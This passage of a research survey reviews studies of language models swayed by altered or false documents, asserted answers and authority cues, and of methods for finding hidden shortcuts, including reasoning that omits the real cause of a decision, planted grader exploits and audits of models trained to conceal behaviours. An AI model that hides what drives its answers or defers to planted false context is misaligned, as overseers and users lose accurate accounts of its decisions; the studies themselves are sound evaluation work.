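Suppose a loan file includes the bank's new policy, which allows debts of up to half an applicant's income, while the model learned in training that lenders usually stop well below that. The policy should win, because the bank sets its own limits. But if the file includes a letter claiming that people who have defaulted twice are the safest borrowers, the model's own knowledge should win. A test that always rewards following the document, or always penalizes it, will score one of these cases wrongly.

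Existing tests differ on whether a model should follow an altered document. Windisch reversed the results in cancer-trial abstracts and counted a model as right if it followed the altered text. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) altered trial reports in a similar way but treated unquestioning acceptance as a safety problem. *ClashEval* (2024), an early example of the second approach, planted errors in documents and found that six models replaced their own correct answers with the planted ones more than 60% of the time, though less often when the error was more extreme.

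### Trials of heroin and bowling balls

Mo and colleagues built the MedCounterFact dataset from 203 questions based on Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of medical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and comes with reports of the relevant trials. GPT-5-mini replaced every mention of the treatment in the question and reports but left the results unchanged. The replacement was a made-up word such as "blirbex," a real treatment for some other condition, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illegal substance such as mustard gas or heroin. The researchers added "toxic dose" where an overdose of the substance can kill. GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the toxic versions, leaving 809 altered items.

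The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, three Llama models, two versions of OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a small medical model. All are well behind today's leading systems. The models mostly answered questions about the altered reports as they had for the real treatment, and it made little difference whether the treatment had been replaced with a nonsense word or a poison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified up to 80% of the responses about toxic substances as showing no awareness that anything was wrong. It applied that label slightly too often. In a check of 70 responses, it gave the label to 37, while human annotators gave it to 33.

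The models' answers alone do not show that they were gullible. If the question is what the supplied trials found, "higher" can be accurate even when the treatment is heroin. The standard prompt also defined "uncertain" as the answer for missing or imprecise evidence, not absurd evidence, so a model that followed the definitions had little reason to choose it. Mo and colleagues accept that following the evidence more closely is not necessarily better or worse.

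Another of their prompts gives stronger evidence of a fault. It told the models to question whether the claims were plausible and to lean toward "uncertain" if they were not. Each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was still less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. The instruction clearly covered bowling balls, and the models mostly failed to apply it.

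Accepting a trial of "blirbex" is more reasonable, since new drugs have unfamiliar names and a model may have no other evidence. Worryingly, the models treated heroin in much the same way. They answered "uncertain" more often when asked the question without the reports, so they did have some relevant knowledge.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell treatments from everyday objects using Qwen2.5-7B's internal state. After the model had read about six mentions of "toaster" in an altered report, the classifier labeled the word as a treatment. Putting the word into random sentences from trial reports did not have this effect. This is one word in one small model, but it suggests that the altered report can change how the model represents the object before it answers.

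### The same conflict under different instructions

Sun, Bai and Dredze (*Task Matters*, 2026) kept the conflict the same and varied what the model was asked to do with it. They asked each model a question in several wordings, and counted an answer as the model's belief only if it gave that answer every time and rejected the alternative. They then found or wrote passages that agreed with this belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believes that boulders made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an absurd one is that they come from an alien dance party.

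The same beliefs and passages then went into five tasks.

| Task | What the model receives | Answer scored as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One passage | A sentence copied from the passage |
| Passage only | One passage, with an instruction to ignore its own beliefs | The passage's answer |
| Memory only | One passage, with an instruction to ignore it | The model's original belief |
| Combined | One contradicting passage | Both answers, with the conflict explained |
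| Retrieval | Two conflicting passages, with no instruction about which source to trust | Both answers, with the conflict explained |

Conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge had little effect on copying, but it lowered scores on tasks that required knowledge. On the passage-only task, GPT-5.2, the strongest of the six models, scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones because its own beliefs interfered. On the memory-only task, the passages interfered, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% with agreeing passages to 71.8% with absurd ones and 33.7% with plausible contradictions. Stronger or weaker instructions changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

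The 33.7% shows that GPT-5.2 did not follow the instruction to ignore the passage. It does not mean that the model was wrong about the world two-thirds of the time, because the questions came from datasets in which more than one answer is acceptable, and the memory-only task counts the model's original belief as correct.

Sun and colleagues also added a short rationale to the plausible contradictions, explaining why the passage disagreed with the model's belief. The rationale made models rely more on the passage, but it did not make them better at deciding which source to use. Accuracy rose on the passage-only task, where models should use the passage, and fell on the memory-only task, where they should ignore it.

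The reasons in the rationale may not have mattered much. As a control for length, the researchers repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the version with a rationale. Repetition adds no evidence, but it improved passage-only accuracy about as much as the rationale did, or more, and did less harm on the memory-only task.

The two kinds of test can score the same behavior in opposite ways. In the retrieval task, a model earns full marks for presenting both answers as possible, even if one of them is the alien dance party, and loses marks if it dismisses the dance party and gives only the sensible answer. In MedCounterFact, dismissing an absurd claim would count as awareness.

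The same conflict can arise when a model grades answers, so a test meant to reward following the document can penalize it instead. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, according to a passage, people can treat a toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question is whether home treatment is possible, and the expected answer is "yes." A model answered in line with the passage, but GPT-4o, the grader, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 graded examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

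### One true document among false ones

Real systems often give a model several documents that disagree. Amirshahi's (2026) master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, tested six models on health questions from two collections that experts had annotated for misinformation research. With helpful documents, the models' answers agreed almost completely with the correct ones. Documents generated from scratch to mislead could reduce agreement to near zero, and were more damaging than existing harmful documents.

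Adding one helpful document to an otherwise misleading set substantially improved the models' answers. A model that sided with the majority of documents would not have improved, so the models were probably using something else, such as their own knowledge or the quality of the text. The models also resisted misleading documents better on questions about COVID-19 than on general health questions.

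In a second study, Amirshahi gave five models claims to check, some scientific and some from news rumors, along with one or two documents. The models frequently reversed their verdicts when the documents took the opposite position. A model should do this if it is asked whether a document supports a claim. But if it is asked whether the claim is true, one document should change its verdict only as much as the reliability of its source justifies. The verdicts also depended on the order of the documents, which is an error in both cases.

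*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from true statements. It pairs 10,932 medical questions with false statements written to support the wrong options. Adding one false statement reduced average accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0% and overturned 51.5% of the answers that had been correct. When the prompt instead contained a true statement for the right option and a false one for every wrong option, accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added statements. Even then, 18.7% of the originally correct answers became wrong, but overall accuracy barely fell because the true statements also corrected answers that had been wrong.

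Some of these answers would have changed without the false statement. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) asked a 14-billion-parameter model the same questions again with nothing added, and 20.5% of its correct answers became wrong. Only 5.2% changed to the wrong option that a false statement would have supported, so counting only changes to that option gives a cleaner measure. In MedMisBench, this lowers the measured effect of a single false statement from 51.5% to 45.4%, which is still far too large to be ordinary variation.

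A few of the false statements may also have made the supposedly wrong answer defensible. Clinicians and other medical reviewers judged the original answer still correct in 84.3% of the items they checked, so disputed items cannot account for most of the effect.

A model that can search can look for other evidence instead of choosing between its memory and the prompt. On the hardest questions in MedMisBench, a single false statement overturned 81.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers without search, but only 16.1% with it. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share was still 40.7% with search.

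### Assertions without evidence

Linzmayer and Elhadad used 8,627 of the MedMisBench questions to compare false evidence with an assertion without evidence. One version of each question added a fabricated medical claim that supported a wrong option. Another only asserted that the same option was correct, as in "The correct answer is D." The table shows how often three models chose the wrong option.

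| Model | Nothing added | Fabricated claim | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12% | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 21% | 49% |

The bare assertion misled every model more than the fabricated claim did, by 10 to 27 points. The assertion names an option, while the fabricated claim leaves the model to work out which option it supports, so a model could believe a false claim about the liver's drainage and still choose the right answer. A sentence after the options that gives "the correct answer" may also look like an answer key, which is usually reliable. The gap may therefore not mean that models prefer assertions to reasons.

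Readers would often be unable to tell that the assertion had influenced the response. In a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4's visible response left out the assertion in 87% of cases and the fabricated claim in 52%.

The models distinguished between sources. Compared with a prompt with nothing added, GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 points more often when the assertion was attributed to a clinical guideline and 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient. Discounting a patient's view of which exam option is correct seems reasonable, but a model that similarly discounted a patient's account of symptoms would be ignoring evidence.

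In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) measured how often models switched from a correct answer to a particular wrong option when the prompt attributed that option to a source. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages, each under 11 prompts, and collected 220,000 answers in all. Models switched 41.1% of the time when the prompt said "A subject expert chose option X" and 12.5% of the time when it said "Most people who saw this question chose option X." The rate for the expert prompt ranged from 17.0% for GPT-5.4 to 66.0% for Gemma-4-31B. heise online's *Medical False Statements* describes a similar contrast in a study of medical misinformation, where appeals to a senior clinician made models more likely to accept a false claim and appeals to popularity made them less likely.

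The researchers also varied how reliable the source was supposed to be.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma switched its answer most often when the source was described as 90% reliable, but its switching rate also varied most with the stated reliability. Qwen followed a source described as usually wrong as often as one described as usually right, which is hard to defend under any view of how much to trust sources. Ravikiran and Vohra do not conclude that deferring to the sources was irrational, since the models had no information showing that the researchers had assigned the sources wrong answers.

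Both studies also tried true assertions, so we can estimate how often an assertion must be true for a model to benefit from it. Let G be the gain in accuracy from a true assertion, L the loss from a false one, and q the share of assertions that are true. The model benefits on balance when:

q × G > (1 − q) × L, or q > L ÷ (G + L)

In Ravikiran and Vohra's study, the models' pooled accuracy was 49.9% with an irrelevant sentence added, 84.9% when the expert was right and 30.0% when the expert was wrong. G is therefore 35.0 percentage points and L is 19.9, so the models would benefit from any expert who was right more than about 36% of the time. Most real experts would easily exceed that, although their mistakes might be more tempting than the randomly chosen wrong options used here.

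GPT-5.4 needs a more reliable source on the medical questions. Its accuracy was 78.1% without an assertion and 44.0% with a false one, so L is 34.1. A true assertion raised its accuracy to between 88% and 100%, so G is about 10 to 22. To break even, the assertions would have to be true at least 61–78% of the time. GPT-5.4 already knew most of the answers, so true assertions had less room to raise its accuracy and false ones had more room to lower it.

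### Stating which source has authority

Researchers could resolve much of this disagreement by stating which source has authority for each task and scoring answers against that rule. The table gives four possible rules.

| Task | Source with authority | What a false or altered document should do |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the supplied trials found | The trial reports | Change the reported finding, with a warning if the treatment is dangerous or absurd |
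| Advise a patient on whether to take a treatment | Established medical knowledge, updated by credible trials | Leave the advice unchanged if the document is not credible |
| Apply the bank's lending policy | The policy document | Change the decision, even if the policy is unusual |
| Judge whether a claim is true | No single source | Move the verdict only as far as the source's reliability justifies |

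Under the first two rules, a model could correctly report that the altered trials favored heroin and correctly advise a patient not to take it. MedCounterFact uses only one question, so it cannot credit both answers.

The tests would also need cases in which the document is right and the model's knowledge is wrong or out of date. The main figures from MedMisBench and from Ravikiran and Vohra cover only false statements, so a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score. The unpaired car-wash question is one-sided in the same way.

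Some rules will remain hard to write. "Trust the document unless it is implausible" settles the bowling ball case, but it could also lead a model to reject a surprising trial result that is correct. Someone has to decide how much evidence should overcome the model's doubts, and should require more when a mistake could kill a patient.

The clearest failures came when the prompt stated a rule, as with GPT-5.2's 33.7% on the memory-only task and the models' weak response to Mo and colleagues' skeptical prompt. Zhou and colleagues' explicit warning that the added medical context might be false also had little effect, reducing the share of overturned answers by only 10 to 14 points. The 41.1% switch rate for experts is harder to call a failure, because the prompt gave no rule for how far to trust an expert.

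## Whether shortcut use can be found when the cue is not known in advance

A counterfactual edit can test only a cue that someone has thought of. The bank's testers would think of the manager's note and the applicant's name, but they might not think of the tone of the applicant's letter. If the model favors formal letters, none of their edits will reveal it. Researchers have tried to find such overlooked cues by having language models propose cues to test, by reading the tested model's explanations of its decisions, and by measuring signals inside the model.

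### Searching for cues automatically

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) search for shortcuts in text classifiers, models trained to sort text into fixed categories. Their main example is MultiNLI, one of the collections of sentence pairs in which the answer can often be guessed from the second sentence alone.

To start the search, a language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. Each pattern is written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. A computer then runs every pattern on every example and keeps a pattern only if one label is unusually common when it is present, and if this also holds in a separate part of the data.

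A pattern can be linked to a label in the training data without the classifier using it. The next step is therefore to test the classifier on conflict cases already in that data, where the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one that usually goes with it. A pattern passes this test if the classifier gives the usual label more often on these cases than on examples without the pattern.

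Conflict cases may differ from other examples in other ways too, so the last step is a counterfactual edit. GPT-4o rewrites an example to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it clearly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label.

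The search found ten patterns in MultiNLI, including word overlap and negation, which researchers had earlier found by hand. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten. Searching the data without testing the models would have wrongly identified this pattern as a shortcut.

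Ravuru and Srivastava chose these two models because earlier work had established which shortcuts each one uses, so they could check their results against a known answer. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 kept the right label. As a further control, they searched for shortcuts in sentiment classifiers, where the strongest patterns are words that express the sentiment. The edits confirmed none of the 13 testable patterns as shortcuts. This is some evidence that the method avoids false alarms, but the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the classifier could still rely on other words with the same meaning.

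The search also found cues that simple word counts missed. In a set of online comments labeled toxic or not, the ten words most closely tied to the labels were all insults. UNMASK's patterns included all but two ("male" and "female") of the eight identity groups that annotators had marked in the data. Retraining BERT to rely less on the confirmed MultiNLI patterns raised its accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' word-overlap test from about 52% to 65%, where chance is 50%.

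UNMASK needs labeled training data and the classifier's output probabilities. A bank that trained its own classifier has both, but a bank using a commercial chat model usually has no access to the training data. It could substitute its own loan files, but UNMASK discards any pattern that does not predict the outcome in the data it searches. It would therefore miss a cue that the chat model learned to favor elsewhere if that cue does not predict the outcome in the bank's files. The method also misses cues that are hard to express as code, such as topic or style, so it might never propose the formal letter as a cue.

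*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) describes a search that needs only sample inputs and the tested model's written answers. Another language model reads 30 inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes features that might affect the decision. For each feature, it writes instructions for making two versions of an application, one that adds or emphasizes the feature and one that removes it. The tested model then makes a decision on each version of up to 2,500 applications.

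For each feature, the search counts the applications that the model accepts only with the feature and those that it accepts only without it. Random flips go both ways about equally often, so the search flags a feature only if the two counts differ by more than chance would explain, with a stricter threshold when it tests more features. This deals with the noise that made ICE-Guard's flip rates hard to interpret, but it would miss a feature that helps some applicants and hurts just as many others. The search also drops any feature that the model's reasoning cites in more than 30% of the flipped cases, because it is meant to find influences that a reader of the reasoning would overlook.

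When seven models made hiring, loan and university admission decisions, the uncited features changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. A formal tone in the application raised two Gemma models' loan approval rates by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and the bank's testers might not think to check for tone. Adding one sentence that gave the applicant a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 points, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one of those cases, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one version of the application and as acceptable in the other.

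To check the search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to favor or disfavor each of 20 features, either secretly or openly. The search caught 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly left out all 40 open ones. In all six misses, the program that reads the model's reasoning wrongly concluded that the reasoning cited the feature. None of the misses occurred because the proposing model failed to propose the feature, so the test provides little evidence about that failure, which is the search's most important weakness. In five repeat runs on one model, the search found a gender effect every time and an English-proficiency effect four times.

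The search can also miss a cue that it has tested, because it counts a feature as cited even when the reasoning describes it as irrelevant, as Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning often did with applicants' backgrounds. If the reasoning dismisses a cue but the cue still affects the decision, the search will not report it. In addition, 42% of the proposed features were never tested because a language model judged that the edits would also change something else.

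*RewardExplainer* (2026) applied a similar idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It proposed explanations for the scores of 50 pairs of answers, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and identified six suspected biases.

### Reading the model's own account

Reading a model's reasoning would take much less work than running thousands of edits. The usual test of whether the reasoning is informative comes from Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biased hints to questions and checked whether the explanations mentioned the hints when the answers changed.

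*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to agents, which often find information in emails and files. Its cues reveal a user's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics. The same wording appears either in the user's message or in a tool return, the text an agent gets back when it opens something like an inbox. Some cues summarize the preference, while others, such as a browsing history, require the model to infer it.

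The researchers measured three rates:

cue-following rate: CFR = share of answers that match the preference

stated rate: VCR = share of those matching answers whose reasoning states a decision to adapt to the preference

unstated rate: UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

For example, if half the answers match the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, the unstated rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

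All 15 open models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool return, by between 8 points (GLM 5.2) and 77 points (OLMo 3.1-32B). All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. The unstated rate was 3 to 21 points higher for tool returns. These results are discouraging for finding unknown cues, because such a cue is more likely to be buried in a document than stated by the user.

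Instructions did little to fix this. Asking the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in unstated rates for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the unstated rate for user messages rose. A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, also tried to detect from the transcripts which answers had followed a preference. Its AUROC was 0.71–0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Also giving GPT-5.6-Luna the models' reasoning raised its AUROC by 0.01–0.02 for user messages and by no detectable amount for tool returns.

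Gema and colleagues checked their ratings with a second grading model, which found the same pattern but gave higher stated rates for every model. A more serious problem is that an answer can match a preference by coincidence. Each scenario appears with both opposing preferences, so a model that ignored the cue but always took a side would match it half the time. The pooled cue-following rates were 43–58%. The researchers counted only cases where the model had not taken a firm position without the cue, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. When a match is coincidental, there is no influence to mention in the reasoning. Comparing each model's answers under the two opposing cues would show how many answers the cue changed.

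A different approach is to work out what drives a model's choices and compare that with what it names. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. After choosing, the model named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers fitted this formula to each model's choices on 400 problems:

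log [p ÷ (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. The driver of a choice is the attribute whose product β_f × d_f most favors the predicted option. For example, suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.0 and safety has a weight of 0.8. If A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, the products are 1.0 and 1.6, so safety is the driver.

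The formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the attribute the model named matched the driver in only 61.0% of cases. This figure understates the accuracy of the models' accounts. When the formula predicts the wrong option, its driver favors the option the model rejected, so a mismatch is almost guaranteed. If all those cases were mismatches, the models named the driver in about 76% of the remaining cases (61.0 ÷ 80.4). Many of the other mismatches occurred when the top two attributes were close. The named attribute differed from the driver of the option the model chose in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the top two attributes were closest, and in 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

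Freedman and Toni tested the drivers by removing attributes. In 314 cases where the driver differed from the attribute the model named, removing the driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the named attribute changed it 36.0% of the time. Some of these changes were probably noise, since the models often chose differently when only the order of the options or attributes changed, or when given the same prompt again. The difference between the two rates is still good evidence that the formula was usually more accurate than the model's own account.

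This method needs only repeated queries, so the bank could use it on any model. But the tester has to list the attributes first, so although the method can show that the employer's name outweighs the repayment record, it can't detect a cue that nobody listed.

Estimates of how honestly models report their reasons also depend on which answers the researchers include. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* warns against the common practice of scoring only the cases that the model answered correctly. Let C be 1 when the model's original answer is right and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 when the model also gives the right new answer after the researchers change an intermediate value in the problem. The average of A among correct answers is E[AC] ÷ P(C = 1), and subtracting the average over all answers gives the bias:

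Δ = E[AC] ÷ P(C = 1) − E[A] = Cov(A, C) ÷ P(C = 1)

The bias is zero only if A and C are uncorrelated. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, GLM-5.3 responded correctly to the change 50.7% of the time overall, but 58.1% of the time on problems it had originally solved. All four models with imperfect accuracy showed a positive bias, though it was statistically clear for only two. The bias arose partly because problems with fewer steps were easier both before and after the change. The researchers detected no shortcut use in these runs, so the results can't be used to estimate how much shortcuts add to the bias.

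In the invented loan files, the model that always follows the manager gets every conflict case wrong, so a tester who scored only its correct decisions would discard every file that could reveal the shortcut.

### Confidence and activations

If a model's text does not reveal a shortcut, its internal state might. ConfLens, the method in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, looks for signs that a model settled on its answer before doing the reasoning. After each step, the tester interrupts the model and forces it to begin its final answer. The tester then records the probability pᵢ of every possible next token, or piece of text, and calculates:

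confidence = Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

ConfLens scores a model's confidence as zero when the model is certain of the next token, and the score becomes more negative as the probability spreads over more options. It plots confidence against progress through the reasoning and measures the area under the curve. A large area means the model was confident early, which ConfLens treats as a sign of a shortcut.

The researchers tested whether shortcut use can be found without knowing the cue in advance, using three small models and three planted shortcuts. In the first, the prompt attributed the right answer to a Stanford professor. In the second, the models learned during training that the question's index number was the answer. In the third, the grader that rewarded the models in training also accepted wrong answers with a certain feature, such as being divisible by 5. An answer counted as shortcut use if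 it passed only because of the hint or the faulty grader.

ConfLens had an AUROC of 0.78–0.95 on mathematics and 0.64–0.77 on code. It also separated the two kinds of reasoning better than GPT-4o did by reading the text. On mathematics, its F1 score, which reflects both missed shortcuts and false alarms and is at best 1, was 0.73–0.95, compared with 0.59–0.66 for GPT-4o. Asking the models to rate their own confidence was a poor way to detect shortcuts. In most settings, they reported less confidence when using one.

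To use ConfLens, the bank would need token probabilities and the ability to interrupt the model, which many commercial services do not offer. It would also need labeled examples of shortcut use, which the researchers used to set the alarm threshold. Early confidence can also be justified, as when a model immediately refuses an applicant with no income and three defaults. The mathematics tests used only challenging problems, so they don't show how many false alarms ConfLens would raise on such easy cases. An alarm also marks a case as suspicious without identifying the cue.

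Probes require even more access because they use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one piece of information from these activations. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained one probe to predict the right answer and another to predict the shortcut. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. Singh measures the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. Singh takes alignment to mean that the shortcut is mixed up with the task.

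Singh trained two models with about a billion parameters each on data in which a shortcut predicted the answer 99% of the time. In the capitalization task, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lowercase. In the speaker-prefix task, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". In the third task, the shortcut was word overlap between two sentences. The remedy was a training penalty that pushed the two directions apart. The table shows accuracy on test data where the shortcut did not help, and how much higher accuracy was on data where the shortcut helped, before the remedy was applied.

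| Shortcut | Model | Accuracy without the shortcut, before → after remedy | Gap before remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | Llama 3.2 1B | 69.6% → 79.6% | 30.2 points |
| Capitalization | Gemma 3 1B | 61.2% → 71.2% | 37.4 |
| Word overlap | Llama 3.2 1B | 80.2% → 90.2% | 15.0 |
| Word overlap | Gemma 3 1B | 81.3% → 91.3% | 13.0 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama 3.2 1B | 86.0% → 85.8% | 14.0 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma 3 1B | 88.2% → 88.0% | 11.5 |

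The remedy had no effect when applied to the speaker prefix. The probes could easily read the prefix from the activations, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the task's (cosine below 0.01). Singh concludes that the measure identifies which shortcuts are harmful and worth treating.

The gaps contradict this. Llama lost 14.0 points to the speaker prefix, almost as many as to word overlap, even though the prefix's score was near zero. An older remedy, which retrains the model with extra weight on its own mistakes, recovered 2.1 of those points, so the harm was at least partly treatable. A low score may predict that Singh's remedy will fail, but it does not show that the shortcut is harmless. The successful results also need repeating, because a gain of exactly 10.0 points in all four cases would be a remarkable coincidence. Training the second probe requires examples labeled with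 the shortcut, so testers can use this method only for cues they already know.

### Testing the methods against each other

These studies used different models, cues and definitions of success, so their scores do not show which method works best. A blind test would allow a direct comparison. One team would train some models to use particular cues, leave others clean, and give them all to other teams without saying which were which. Each team would have to name the cue, and its answer would be checked with counterfactual edits on new cases. The clean models would show the false-alarm rate, which matters to a bank that has to investigate every alarm.

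*AuditBench* (2026) is close to this design but covers hidden behaviors in general. It gives an AI investigator different sets of tools to discover the behaviors planted in 56 models, some of which were trained not to confess. The investigator did best with tools that only query the model. Some tools that performed well alone did not help it, so a method like ConfLens may not help find more shortcuts even if its AUROC is high. Internal measures also need checking against an outside standard, because they can get the direction of a difference wrong. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared several such measures on two models. All of them detected a difference, but one ranked the models in the reverse of the predicted order.

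Planted cues may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of written reasoning, whose known answers are tied to particular tasks. *AuditBench* found that how hard a behavior was to find depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it into the model. A convincing test would therefore include both cues that models pick up from ordinary skewed data and cues that researchers instruct them to follow.

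Until such a test exists, the automated searches deserve the most trust for this purpose, because they name a cue that anyone can check with new edits. They cannot show how many cues they missed, but comparing two separate searches would give a rough idea. If one finds 10 confirmed cues, another finds 8, and 5 are on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 10 × 8 ÷ 5 = 16, which means that about 3 cues are on neither list. This assumes that the searches are independent, but two language models probably overlook many of the same cues, which would make the estimate too low. The bank would therefore do better to compare a model's list with one written by its own loan officers.

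## Whether removing or averaging over the cue gives better decisions

The bank can delete the manager's note before the model reads the file, or it can show the model several versions of the file, each with a different recommendation, and average the answers. Both remedies require the bank to know that the note sways its model, but neither requires retraining. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), by contrast, proposes training objectives for demographic cues.

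### Deleting the cue

Deleting the cue works only if the model that decides never sees the original. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Each decision came in eight versions that stated the person's race and gender and one that left them out. Stating them shifted the log-odds of GPT-4.1's answer by an average of 3.85, where log-odds are log(p ÷ (1 − p)) and p is the answer's probability.

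One attempted remedy was to place a redacted rewrite after the full scenario and tell the model to answer from the rewrite alone. The answers no longer favored any group systematically, but GPT-4.1's differed by 7.25 from those it gave when it had seen only the redacted text, a larger gap than without the remedy.

Sending the redacted text to a fresh copy of the model avoids this problem if the redaction is complete. When the models wrote their own redactions, gendered pronouns remained in 18–33% of GPT-4.1's and 65–78% of Qwen's, depending on the prompt. The bank should also treat the fresh copy's answer as final. In a test with disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 received the fresh copy's verdict and could overrule it. It kept 83% of the verdicts that favored the user and 76% of those that favored the other side.

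*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) introduced an early method for removing the cue. Llama-2-70B-chat first rewrote each question without the user's opinion and then answered the rewrite. On factual questions that included an opinion, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% it reached when the questions contained no opinion. The method also removed correct suggestions, which had been helping the model. A rewrite can omit facts that the model needs, but keeping the original text alongside it brings the opinion back.

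Deleting one field can also leave others that reveal the same information. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to résumés without names and tested 18 models in a Singapore setting. The models could identify the applicant's ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. In head-to-head comparisons with a résumé that lacked these details, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 points on average. Some activities could be relevant to the job, but in four models the version with Chinese-associated languages won most often even when only the languages differed.

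Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, found a similar leak with almost no effect on decisions. They gave every résumé the same language line and varied only the prose about community work and interests. Nine open models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average, but the minority versions' suitability scores differed from the Anglo versions' by less than 0.13 points out of 100. Tan and colleagues had given their applicants small weaknesses, whereas Chen and Xiao's applicants met every mandatory requirement and most models shortlisted all of them, so a weak cue could do little to change the decisions. A leak means the masking is incomplete, but the bank has to retest the masked files to learn whether it changes any decisions.

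### Averaging over versions of the file

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) give averaging a mathematical basis in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. Their method, CTTA, is based on a causal model of the data. In the bank's case, let Y be 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 otherwise, let E be the intended evidence, and let S be the manager's recommendation. Y affects the text of the file only through E. S also affects the text, and it happens to be correlated with Y in the training data. At a new branch, the relationship between S and Y may change in any way, while everything else stays the same.

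The aim is a prediction whose expected error stays the same however that link changes. The best such prediction is P(Y = 1 | E), the chance of repayment given the evidence alone. The model cannot output this probability directly because it has also learned to use S.

CTTA therefore uses an editor, usually a second language model. Given a file x and a recommendation s, the editor returns τ(x, s), a copy in which the manager recommends s and the evidence is unchanged. The model then gives its probability of repayment, m, for each copy, and CTTA takes a weighted average:

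f(x) = Σ w_s(x) × m(τ(x, s)), with weights that add up to 1

Suppose two files are identical except that the manager recommends approval in one and refusal in the other. The editor turns each file into the same two copies, so the model produces the same two probabilities for both files. If the weights are also the same, the averages are equal and the manager's actual recommendation has no effect. The recommendation could still affect the result if the weights depended on it. For example, putting all the weight on the copy that matches the original would return the model's original answer.

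### A worked example

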